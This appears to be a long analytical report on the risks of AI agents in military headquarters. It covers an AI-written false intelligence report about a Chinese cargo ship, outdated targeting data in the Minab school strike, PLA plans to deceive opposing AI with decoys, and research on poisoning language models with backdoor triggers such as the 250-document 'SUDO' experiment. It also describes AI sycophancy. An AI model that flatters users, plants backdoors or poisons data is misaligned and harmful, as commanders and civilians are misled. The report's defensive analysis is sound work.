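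Headquarters also pass information between networks of different classification, for example from a secret American network to one shared with allies. A filter between the networks, often called a guard, checks each message's label and signature, confirms that every field has the expected form, and blocks any message that fails. Some connections use hardware that can physically send data in only one direction.

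Guards work well on messages with fixed fields, such as a track with a position, a time and a type. Agents write prose, which is much harder to filter. A guard can block a listed code word, but it will probably miss "someone in their headquarters told us". A cautious design would let agents send only fixed fields across the boundary and have a person review any prose. One-way hardware that carries reports up from an open network to a secret one stops secrets from flowing down, but it still lets planted text in.

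### Four permitted records and one secret

All these controls examine one record or message at a time, but some secrets are revealed only by combining several. Garrett Lee of Broadcom, whose division sells security software, gave a hypothetical case that MeriTalk reported in November 2026. An AI system with permission to read maintenance, supply, readiness and deployment data could work out which units will struggle over the next 60 days, although no single document contains that assessment.

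To see how this works, suppose an air-defence battery with 12 launchers is due to protect the bridge. A logistics officer's agent may read four records, all at the same low classification:

- The maintenance schedule sends four launchers to the workshop from 10 to 20 March.
- The readiness list shows three other launchers out of action, waiting for a cooling pump.
- The supply record says the next pumps arrive on 24 March.
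- The movement order has the battery take over the defence of the bridge on 12 March.

The officer asks which units will have problems this spring. The agent subtracts four and three from twelve, compares the dates, and replies that the bridge will have only five working launchers from 12 to 20 March. That answer would be very useful to an enemy planning an air attack. Yet the gateway correctly approved all four requests, every label was accurate, and nobody broke a rule.

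The NSA's advice to classify an AI system's output at the level of its input fails here, because every input has a low classification. Officials have known for decades that individually harmless facts can be sensitive when combined, and US classification rules allow them to classify such compilations. A staff officer could combine these facts for one battery in an afternoon, but an agent can do it for every unit in the theatre and keep the results in its memory.

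A headquarters could write rules that automatically make text secret if it contains a dangerous combination of facts, such as a unit's shortage together with its location and dates. Such rules catch only the combinations that somebody thought of. The policy service could track what each agent has read and refuse the fourth record, but two agents could divide the reading between them, and the logistics officer has a legitimate need for the answer. The safest option would be to treat every agent's conclusions as secret until a person lowers the classification, but this would be slow, and the people running a programme meant to speed up decisions would be tempted to drop it.

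### Whether military AI is vulnerable in new ways

The Atlantic Council claims that AI in military systems creates no vulnerabilities "fundamentally new in kind" compared with existing cyber risks. It argues that the consequences differ because forces come to depend on these systems to see and decide. In one of its future scenarios, disciplined cyber hygiene and resilient power supplies keep AI's risks manageable.

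NGC2 supports the claim, because open access, missing logs and unchecked code are among the oldest faults in computing, and the remedies above predate AI agents. The inference about the launchers is also an old problem, though it can now happen faster. The July exercise also supports the Council's recommendation that forces keep rehearsed backups. Some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of NGC2, and others had kept whiteboard maps because they were still learning to use their tablets.

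However, Chiulli's memo gives the Council's claim less support than it appears to, because he assessed a platform and its human users and was unlikely to find a weakness peculiar to agents. The main challenge to the claim is that an agent can mistake data for trusted context, which is unrelated to a missing password check.

If the prototype's faults are "not new in kind" and the remedies are well known, a lack of knowledge does not explain them. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, the Pentagon's cyber defence commander, has warned that decades of delayed maintenance left its networks in "potential peril" for the AI age, according to Harper (2026), in *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’*. He called the ways an adversary could use cyber agents "mind-boggling". An attacker with such agents can look for ordinary faults much faster, so ten days between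 a warning and a fix may come to seem long.

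## The false intelligence report about a Chinese cargo ship

A headquarters could fix every flaw described in Chiulli's memo and still act on false data produced by its own staff and software. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had written the report with a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

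CNN relied on unnamed sources. Four said the military moved to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. Dozens of outlets repeated the story, but they all drew on CNN and so don't independently confirm it.

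### From the manifest to the aircraft

The intelligence behind the report came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii and concerned the ship's manifest, or cargo list. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about the manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, gathered from intercepted transmissions, and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn that answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*.

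Commanders treated the report as accurate. Shortly before the planned operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered the chatbot's role and stopped the boarding. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

CNN quoted the view that the report "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have reacted. In April, US forces seized an Iranian-flagged ship in the Gulf of Oman, and President Trump said it contained "a gift from China", which Beijing denied, according to AFP's *China denies US-detained ship in Middle East contained 'gift' for Iran* (2026). No source connects that ship with the one in CNN's story. Boarding a Chinese vessel would have challenged Beijing more directly than seizing an Iranian-flagged one, and doing so on false grounds would have made the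 crisis harder to defuse.

### What nobody has established

CNN could not find out what the cargo was. The chatbot may have invented the nuclear link, or it may have confused a harmless item with a similar one that weapons makers use, a mistake a specialist could also make.

It is also unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* notes that nobody has said whether it was a tool on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal. A former senior official told CNN that the government's tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If so, the choice of tool may have made little difference to accuracy. But it would matter a great deal for confidentiality, because an analyst who typed secret intercepts into a public chatbot would have sent them outside the government's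 networks.

The accounts also differ on who chose the sources. In most, the chatbot combined the intercepts with public information, but the Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst gave it both. An analyst who supplied the intercepts already had the evidence needed to check the answer. But if the chatbot searched government databases on its own, it was already doing part of an agent's job, and the analyst may never have seen the intercepts behind its answer.

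CNN's account does not explain what made officials take a second look. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that there is also no information about which checks, if any, the report went through before reaching the operation's planners.

The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story. An official told The Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to "the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs" (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate (Gulf News, *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*). Their letter cites the press coverage and refers to a "potential AI-hallucination", so it is not independent evidence either.

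Nobody has suggested that an enemy planted anything, so the available evidence points to an error that no attack caused. The tool was a chatbot, and an analyst asked the question and sent out the answer, so the case offers little evidence of how often autonomous agents would make such mistakes. It also doesn't show that AI makes more of them than people do. One of CNN's sources said that similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies but gave no count, and human analysts have misread cargo lists too.

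### How a guess became a finding

The guess was the chatbot's answer to the question, and the analyst knew that a chatbot had produced it. AI then put the guess into the standard format. The people who received the report took it for a finding because nothing showed them where the report's main claim came from.

Military readers trust the standard format because writing such a report by hand takes effort and normally requires the analyst to read the sources. Careless work also used to be visible in the report. AI can now produce the headings, tone and layout without any of that work, so readers can no longer judge much about the evidence from the format.

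Rewriting can also change the content. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Bubble and the Growing National Security Problem*, an opinion piece by a software vendor, describes a test in which Microsoft researchers asked AI models to edit documents repeatedly. After 20 interactions, the leading models had corrupted an average of 25% of the content, and the average across all models was about 50%. The analyst's report probably went through far fewer interactions, and its main error predated the formatting. But the test is a good reason to compare a reformatted report with the original before sending it.

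Better marking would have preserved the difference between the manifest and the chatbot's reading of it. Suppose the manifest listed 40 vacuum pumps, which both uranium enrichment plants and food factories use. The report could then have contained three separate entries:

- **Reported:** The ship is carrying 40 vacuum pumps. Source: the manifest, with the date and number of the Hawaii command's report.
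- **Inferred by AI:** The pumps are for a nuclear weapons programme. The entry names the tool and its version, the question the analyst asked and the records the tool used.
- **Checked by:** Nobody yet.

A commander who read the last line would probably have asked for a check before sending aircraft. The "inferred" label has to stay attached to the claim, so any person or agent who summarised the report would have to copy the label along with the sentence. An "AI-assisted" banner across the top of the report would not show whether a chatbot had corrected the spelling or supplied the conclusion, and readers would stop noticing the banner once most reports carried it.

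The analyst could still have filled in the labels wrongly, and even a correctly labelled guess can be false. The labels only show the next reader what still needs to be checked.

American agencies are still working out how to do this. CIA analysts are experimenting with ways to evaluate and cite what AI gives them, the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, has said, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*. Officials told CNN there was no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before using it in operations. The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI was poorly placed to write one. It had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, shortly before the ship incident, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

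### Why people accept the machine's answer

Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong answer, as the analyst seems to have done, or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

The bias arises partly because checking so rarely finds an error. Suppose a chatbot answers 98 out of 100 questions correctly and each answer takes 15 minutes to check. An analyst who checks them all needs 25 hours to find two errors. If the chatbot improves to 999 correct answers in 1,000, finding one error takes 250 hours. Checking feels more pointless as the tool improves, even though the remaining error may concern a nuclear cargo.

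Recent research suggests that the habit forms easily. According to Defense One (2026), researchers at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, found that people using language models spent less and less time checking the results and relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers called this reliance "cognitive surrender". A Princeton study found that a popular chatbot tended to agree with its users, which raised their confidence without bringing them closer to the truth.

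Neither study followed intelligence staff at work, so the size of the effect among them is uncertain. Analysts may check more than other people because they are trained to doubt sources, but they may check less during a war. Veteran officials told CNN that AI was adding to the pressure to produce intelligence quickly, and that younger analysts were more inclined to trust it. That is an impression, and veterans often doubt their juniors. Defense One quotes a warning that such tools can discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition that helps them spot rare exceptions.

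### A school in an outdated target database

Another case from the same war involves outdated data. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign, missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian city of Minab. They killed an estimated 120 children and nearly 200 people in all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers.

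The Pentagon has not published its investigation, and Trump has said he does not think the United States was to blame. The account below comes from people familiar with the inquiry who spoke to several major news organisations.

The school stood beside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base and had once been part of the same compound. By 2016, satellite images showed a fence between them and a separate school entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Images from 2018 showed a football pitch and children's play markings.

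In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

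Aydogan (2026), summarising a CNN report in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, writes that the Pentagon's target-development platform flagged records that needed re-verification, but commanders set the alerts aside because they wanted to move quickly. Much of the intelligence behind the first targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more dangerous targets first, which left fixed sites such as the one in Minab largely unverified.

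Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, also expected Maven to identify old or conflicting intelligence. Maven did not do so before the strike. There is no evidence that it malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. Palantir said it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies".

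Automation bias explains only part of this. Staff were reassured when Maven gave no warning, while commanders overrode explicit warnings from another system. Both decisions saved time. Commanders and staff in a hurry may trust software when its output allows a strike but not when it recommends a delay.

The case also provides one of the better arguments for AI agents. The strike went wrong without any AI inventing information, and an agent that searched both systems might have found the 2019 remark. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that they hoped for such tools, including an automatic comparison with public sites such as Google Maps that would flag anomalies for a person to review. The newspaper added that the Pentagon had introduced an "agentic AI effort along these lines" that Thursday, the day it launched Agent Network. Palantir has since developed tools that recheck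 the intelligence behind a target.

These would probably help, as long as someone acts on what they find. Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one before the strike, so fewer people would have had the job of taking an agent's warning seriously. Officials later restored a handful of posts.

### What counts as a human check

In March, Military Times reported that a central question in inquiries about Minab was whether a human had verified the accuracy of the target. Approval alone doesn't answer that question, because it shows that somebody with authority agreed, but not what that person looked at or how long they took. In the cargo ship case, the analyst accepted the chatbot's answer and commanders accepted the analyst's report. Each may have assumed that someone earlier in the chain had checked the information. A source familiar with military policy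 told CNN there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or attacks on friendly forces.

A long record of correct approvals is weak evidence that a reviewer checks the reports. An officer who approved all 1,000 reports in a set containing 20 false ones would be right 98% of the time and catch none of the errors. A headquarters could test its reviewers by slipping known false reports into an exercise and counting how many they stop.

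A reviewer can only check such a report properly with access to the original sources, in this case the ship's manifest and the intercepts. Rereading the finished report would not have helped, because it already contained the error and its formatting made the error look well founded.

Checking targets also takes time. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. A single team checking 1,000 targets in a day would have less than 90 seconds for each, and fifty teams working around the clock would have 72 minutes per target. Planners surely prepared many of the targets before the war, so the real figure may have been higher, but officials said the pace reduced the time for checks. American doctrine includes a further, optional step called target vetting, in which officials review new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. One former senior intelligence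 official called it "unthinkable" to skip this step on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command carried it out, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

Finally, a check needs an independent source of information. A second officer who reads the same report has no new evidence, and neither does a second chatbot given the same records. For the ship, this source might have been a specialist in nuclear equipment, the port's loading records or a photograph of the cargo. For the school, a recent satellite image would have been enough.

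*If You Can Run a Spy, You Can Run AI*, an article in The Cipher Brief by three former intelligence officers, compares AI to a human source. Two of the officers had run well-placed sources whose reports were accurate for months, until it emerged that the sources had been filling gaps with inference. The officers advise asking how an AI tool has performed on the specific task, since a chatbot that summarises shipping news well may still be poor at recognising centrifuge parts. They also advise asking what the tool does when it lacks the information to answer.

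Such checks take time that a commander may not have, and a ship with a real nuclear cargo could escape in the meantime. But many early steps can be reversed, so forces can follow a ship or even launch aircraft based on an unverified report, as long as somebody checks it before anyone boards. This is roughly what happened in the spring, and the check came in time. A firmer rule would forbid boarding until a named person had opened the original records and written down what they showed.

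## China's plans to deceive an opponent's military AI

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are preparing to deceive an opponent's AI software. In *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, published in Defense One, Singer and Graham (2025) describe how Chinese troops train for "counter-AI warfare", in which the PLA treats the enemy's AI as a set of targets and assigns work against each part.

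An opponent's military AI depends on data, algorithms and computing power, which Chinese writers also consider essential to their own AI-based warfare, according to CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*. In May 2025 PLA Daily, the newspaper of the commission that commands the armed forces, argued that the most reliable method is to attack all three at once. *PLA Watch #5* (Morris, Gao and Wei, 2025) cites an article by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie, published in the newspaper that month, that called for developing "anti-AI warfare", which probably refers to the same operations.

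At the bridge, the three attacks might look like this:

- Attacks on data change what the sensors see or what the databases contain. With coatings and emitters, the enemy can give an ordinary lorry the radar echo, heat and even engine vibration of a missile launcher.
- Attacks on algorithms exploit a model's habits. Enemy units move in unusual ways, so that software trained on ordinary manoeuvres misidentifies them or wastes time on fruitless searches.
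- Attacks on computing power either destroy data centres and their links ("hard kill") or flood the area with electromagnetic noise that keeps the computers busy ("soft kill").

One likely reason for combining decoys with noise is that a headquarters needs computing power to detect deception. A staff that suspects decoys will want to compare data from more sensors, but may have to skip the comparison if noise has already overloaded its computers.

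Much of this deception relies on old methods. PLA Daily (2021) describes how the Allies hid their plan to land in Normandy in 1944. They sent twice as many scout aircraft to Calais as to Normandy and dropped twice the tonnage of bombs on Calais. German observers could count every aircraft correctly and still expect the landing in the wrong place. The newspaper predicted that such deception would come to target machines as well as people.

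### Decoy guns at Zhurihe

Singer and Graham's main example is a night exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. The Blue force fired on the Red force's artillery and seemed to destroy it in waves. When Blue began to move its guns to avoid return fire, the controllers stopped the exercise and revealed that Blue had already lost more than half of its fire units.

The Red commander explained afterwards that many of the targets were decoy guns and "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops (the heat, radar echoes or radio traffic that reveal them). Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting identified them as real. By firing at them, Blue also revealed the positions of its own guns to Red. An agent that offered targets within seconds might only have helped Blue expose itself sooner.

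The exercise is weaker evidence of Chinese capability than it sounds. Singer and Graham don't say when it took place or how much of the targeting the AI did, and human gunners might have made the same mistake. The PLA also ran both sides and judged the result. Its leaders have reason to distrust such results. At the end of 2025 they issued disciplinary rules warning against "fabricated training results", according to Lim (2026) in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*.

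UA.News' *In China, a PLA brigade introduced mandatory anti-drone training* describes an exercise in which a drone with a thermal camera found Chinese infantry under jungle vegetation and passed their coordinates to simulated artillery. The infantry failed its mission. Scouts in another formation have practised hiding their heat with insulating blankets, wet soil and turf. Dennis Blasko, a former US military attaché in Beijing, warned that units experimenting separately could duplicate work and leave the PLA without standard procedures.

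Newspaper articles are even weaker evidence of capability. Nothing appears in PLA Daily without official authorisation, as Lim points out, so the articles show what the institution endorses. Procurement records are slightly better evidence. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 unclassified requests that the PLA sent to companies in 2023 and 2024. One was for software to recognise camouflaged people, and another was for a system to make deepfakes. Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. They also don't show what the companies delivered.

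The war in Ukraine provides better evidence that decoys work, at least against air defences. Russia launches armed drones alongside unarmed ones made of foam or wood, which carry a lens that gives them a similar radar echo. According to Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. Maurin served in a command post at Pokrovsk and now runs a company that develops decoys, but he calls their effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result" and notes that a system trained on confirmed examples can learn to recognise a known fake.

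Chinese companies already advertise inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts, so a defender should assume that the PLA can put a convincing decoy beside a bridge. It is still unknown whether the PLA can reliably defeat American targeting software.

### An authentic report of a decoy

Suppose the vehicle at the bridge is an inflatable launcher. The drone's report can still pass every security check, because encryption and signatures prove who sent a message, not whether it is true. The enemy only had to place the decoy where the drone's camera would see it, which required no password and left no trace in any log.

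Better network security might even help the enemy if staff start to assume that a verified message must be true. The risk is greater with an agent that reads only the text "launcher, 06:10, signature valid", whereas a person watching the film might see the vehicle wobbling in the wind and realize it is a decoy.

### What a second report is worth

The obvious response is to ask another sensor. How much its answer helps depends on whether the same decoy could have fooled it too.

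Suppose 20% of the suspicious vehicles in an area are real launchers. A sensor reports "launcher" for 90% of the real ones and 10% of the others, so it is nine times as likely to flag a real launcher as any other vehicle. Out of 1,000 suspicious vehicles, it flags 180 of the 200 real launchers and 80 of the 800 others. So 180 of the 260 flagged vehicles, or about 69%, are real launchers.

A second, equally accurate sensor looks at those 260 vehicles. If its mistakes are independent of the first sensor's, it flags 90% of the 180 real launchers, which is 162, and 10% of the 80 others, which is 8. A vehicle that both sensors flag is therefore real in 162 of 170 cases, or about 95%.

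But suppose the other 80 are decoys that fool both sensors, and the second sensor flags the same 260 vehicles as the first. Since 180 of them are real, a flagged vehicle still has a 69% chance of being real after the second report.

The calculation is shorter in odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. One report multiplies the odds by 9, which gives 9 to 4, or 69%. A second independent report multiplies them by 9 again, which gives 81 to 4, or 95%. If both reports depend on the same decoy, multiplying twice counts the same evidence twice.

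Real cases often fall in between. The fourth row below assumes that half of the 80 vehicles are decoys that fool both sensors, and that the second sensor's results for the other half don't depend on the first's.

| Evidence | Real launchers | Other vehicles | Chance that a flagged vehicle is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report yet | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| One sensor | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| Two independent sensors | 162 | 8 | 95% |
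| Two sensors, with decoys fooling both in half of the 80 cases | 162 | 44 | 79% |
| Two sensors that always agree | 180 | 80 | 69% |

At 95%, a commander who strikes every vehicle that both sensors flag hits something other than a launcher about one time in twenty, compared with almost one in three at 69%.

Even 69% may be too high. The ratio of 9 to 1 would normally come from tests, which may have used ordinary lorries rather than decoys. If the enemy builds decoys that the sensor flags as often as real launchers, and these are the only other vehicles around, a report is equally likely whether the vehicle is a launcher or a decoy. The estimate should then stay at 20%, however many such reports arrive.

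### How agents can hide a shared origin

Agents make double counting easier because they read one another's work. Suppose one agent summarises the drone's sighting. An agent at a neighbouring headquarters reads the summary and writes its own report, and a third agent includes that report in a threat assessment. The orchestrator then finds three documents with different authors, wording and times. If it treats them as independent, it multiplies the odds by 9 three times and gets 729 to 4, or more than 99%, although the evidence supports only 69%.

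Every agent's summary may be accurate, but each agent reworded the text, which removed the resemblance that might have helped a staff officer recognise a copy. The error can also reinforce itself if the orchestrator posts its conclusion to the common operating picture, where the first agent may find it an hour later and count it as new confirmation.

Most language models don't work out odds unless told to. They may instead write "several sources confirm", which has the same effect on a reader as stated odds but is harder to check. INSS (2026), an Israeli research institute, writes that users may never see the original manipulation in data poisoning, only its later effects in an AI system's output. The same applies to a decoy if the commander sees only a summary of the film.

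### Ways to catch a decoy

Tracking shared origins prevents the error with the three summaries. The drone's software gives the 06:10 sighting an identification number, and every summary must include that number. An ordinary program then counts separate observations instead of documents, so the orchestrator receives one sighting with three descriptions of it. This does not help if two drones film the same inflatable launcher, because those are two separate observations.

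Headquarters needs different kinds of sensor to detect a decoy. A heat camera, for example, might show that a "launcher" has a cold engine. If a second sensor contradicts the first, and the two are equally accurate with independent errors, the estimated probability that the launcher is real drops from 69% back to 20%. Tangredi (2021), in *Sun Tzu Versus AI*, argued that commercial AI often copes badly with deceptive data, and that armed forces should invest in sensors that can solve the problem.

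Two different sensors are not necessarily independent, because the PLA's idea of counter-data operations includes imitating a vehicle's radar, heat and visual profiles together. Staff should therefore ask what the enemy would have had to fake to produce the evidence. An inflatable decoy is enough to fool a camera, but adding heat, radio traffic, tyre tracks and regular fuel deliveries takes more resources and gives the enemy more chances to make a mistake.

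An active check provokes a reaction. In January 2025 Maurin's command post did not know whether Ukrainian or Russian troops held a trench. Knowing that the Russians were listening, Maurin pretended on the radio to be in the trench and called for help. Two minutes later a Ukrainian drone's heat camera showed two figures and a third, unarmed person coming out of a bunker and searching the position. Maurin concluded that Russian soldiers held the trench and had probably sent a prisoner out with them.

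A drone could fly low over the launcher at the bridge to see whether a crew takes cover. This is much safer than testing the target with artillery, as Blue unintentionally did at Zhurihe. But the check takes time, shows the enemy where headquarters is looking, and can fail if the enemy has stationed a few soldiers beside the decoy. An agent with permission to direct drones could suggest such checks, though a person should probably approve any that might reveal a plan.

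Headquarters can test these defences by using both real and false targets in exercises. A Chinese air force drone regiment did this in August 2023, when its pilots had to sort decoys from real targets. Singer and Graham want American forces to do the same in every major exercise, against opponents equipped with AI and deception kits.

Such an exercise could also test whether the orchestrator's confidence ratings are reliable. The organisers could send one sighting through three agents and see whether the orchestrator's confidence rises. They could also check whether about 95% of the targets it rates at 95% are real.

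The organisers should also count the real targets that agents reject, because more suspicious agents can miss more of them. With the sensors in the table, an agent that requires two independent sensors to agree misses 38 of the 200 real launchers, compared with 20 for an agent that relies on a single sensor. A missed launcher could destroy the column that the commander is trying to protect.

### The PLA's worries about its own AI

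Chinese military writers know that opponents can also deceive China's systems. PLA Daily (2020) described AI algorithms as still vulnerable to poisoned data. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed about 370 of the newspaper's articles on military theory from 2023. Some of these articles warned that an enemy's camouflage and deception mix true data with false, and that the accuracy of the mixed data is hard to verify.

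In April 2025 PLA Daily also warned that commanders could become dependent on technology and amplify biases in the training data. It recommended adding deception to simulations and war games so that officers could practise recognising and overriding bad advice. Morris and colleagues found articles from the following month that openly described incompatible data systems and officers who relied too heavily on automation.

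In June 2026 the newspaper called "AI sycophancy" a "severe threat" as the armed forces rely more on automated systems, according to Liu in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. AI sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear, even when the users are plainly wrong. The newspaper blamed training methods and human feedback. People who rate a model's answers often prefer the ones that agree with them, so the model learns to agree.

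Suppose a commander already expects an attack near the bridge and asks an agent for signs of one. A sycophantic agent lists the launcher and leaves out the evidence against an attack. The commander then feels more certain, although the agent chose the reports because they fitted the commander's view. Automation bias makes this worse, because the commander tends to trust their own opinion more when a machine repeats it.

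An enemy can exploit a commander's expectations by placing a decoy where the commander already expects a launcher. In 2021 PLA Daily described false data designed to cater to an opponent as well as to confuse it. A sycophantic AI agent would make such a deception more likely to work, because it tends to confirm what the commander already believes.

The Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* (2025) presents research by Jonathan Kwik, who recommends better design and better training for users. A headquarters could also test an agent by giving it the same records twice, once with a question that assumes the launcher is real and once with one that assumes it is a decoy. If the agent's conclusion changes with the question, the commander shouldn't rely on either answer.

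### The rule that humans decide

Under the PLA's stated rule, AI may process information and suggest options, but a human commander makes the final decision. In 2024 Lieutenant General He Lei called for strict limits on AI in war and said that people must make life-and-death decisions. PLA Daily usually argues that only a human can bear responsibility for war.

Lim searched the newspaper and found 45 articles from 2018 that stated this rule and 153 from 2025. Over the same period, articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513. The share that stated the rule rose only from about 5% to 6%, so most of the increase reflects greater interest in AI in general. But the newspaper has kept stating the rule as its enthusiasm for AI has grown.

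Other evidence suggests the rule might weaken. Some of the articles Takagi read predict that AI will eventually dominate battlefield decisions. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees decision-support software as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. Purges have also left fewer experienced officers to overrule a machine. They removed many senior commanders, including the chief of the Joint Staff Department, whose post was still vacant when Lim wrote in August 2026.

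Lim adds that the purges may corrupt the PLA's data from inside. An officer who has watched superiors disappear may report that a unit is ready when it is not. Like the drone's film of a decoy, this report is false even though it comes from a genuine source over a secure network. Lim expects this to affect software that uses readiness and supply reports more than software that relies on sensors. PLA Daily discusses both fabricated data and AI, but Lim found no article that connected the pressure to misreport created by the purges with the data that military AI needs.

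A human decision also gives limited protection against deception. At Zhurihe, Blue's commanders could have approved every shot personally and still lost their guns.

### Civilian harm and escalation

A decoy gun mainly endangers the force it fools, though a strike on it can also kill people nearby. The harm from corrupted data is harder to contain, because military AI increasingly combines secret intelligence with commercial and public information. Bresnick and Probasco warn that an attacker who only wants to fool a targeting system may also cause economic losses, civilian harm and escalation. For example, false ship positions could mislead both a navy's AI agent and a coastguard crew searching for a sinking ferry. The Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* adds that civilian and military organisations share and reuse datasets, so corrupted data can also harm humanitarian systems that the attacker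 did not mean to affect.

In March 2026 Iran struck data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain that mainly supported civilian services such as banking and healthcare, according to Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres*. Damaged transformers and cooling systems can take months to replace. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) argues that armed forces make civilian data centres more plausible targets when they put military data in shared commercial clouds. Separate military data centres would reduce this danger, but they would cost more and might be easier for an enemy to identify.

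Deception could cause escalation if it works too well. Suppose an attacker plants false data about missile launcher movements to make an opponent waste fuel on patrols. The opponent's AI agents report that missiles are leaving their bases, and the commander has ten minutes to decide whether to strike first. PLA Daily warned in 2020 that AI shortens the time for decisions and so makes it more tempting to act pre-emptively.

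The Atlantic Council, however, argues that offensive use of AI does not, on its own, raise or lower the nuclear threshold. The evidence so far gives little reason to disagree. The closest known case is probably the Chinese cargo ship, and no enemy is known to have corrupted that data. Armies have also used decoys for centuries, and not every successful trick has widened a war. The risk probably depends on the target. A fake gun in a desert adds little, but false data in a nuclear early-warning system could add a great deal.

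The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* discusses how the United States might also use such attacks to secretly make an opponent's AI less reliable, and warns that others could use the same techniques against American systems. Probasco and colleagues recommend talks between Washington and Beijing on the responsible use of decision-support AI. They think binding commitments are unlikely but hope for shared technical standards. A realistic first step might be an understanding not to tamper with nuclear warning data, since neither government would gain from the other's false alarm.

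## Experiments on poisoned training data

A decoy deceives a finished model. Data poisoning happens earlier, during training, so good sensors and clean databases at headquarters cannot prevent it.

### How bad examples change a model

An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. During training, software shows the model an example, compares the model's answer with the one in the data, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the answer in the data more likely. This process doesn't check whether that answer is true, so the model learns wrong answers the same way it learns right ones.

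The simplest way to poison an image model is to give some pictures the wrong labels. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, labelled as speed limit signs. The trained model still recognises ordinary stop signs but misreads those with a square, which acts as the trigger for a backdoor. *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, describes a military version in which software that tells soldiers from civilians classifies anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. If the trigger is rare in normal use, ordinary tests will probably miss the backdoor.

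Language models learn from text, so an attacker can poison them by planting documents in their training data. Companies usually train these models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers.

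A defence ministry that wants an agent to understand its supply messages would probably buy a commercial model and fine-tune it on old messages. The ministry would inherit any backdoor from pretraining. Fine-tuning could add another if someone had tampered with the old messages or with examples that a contractor wrote.

### The experiment with 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on how many planted documents it takes to create a backdoor, the largest of its kind at the time. The researchers work at Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

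The researchers trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model normally received about 20 tokens of text per weight (a token is a word or part of a word), so the largest read 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text. Each document contained some ordinary writing, then the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets), then random tokens. They wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

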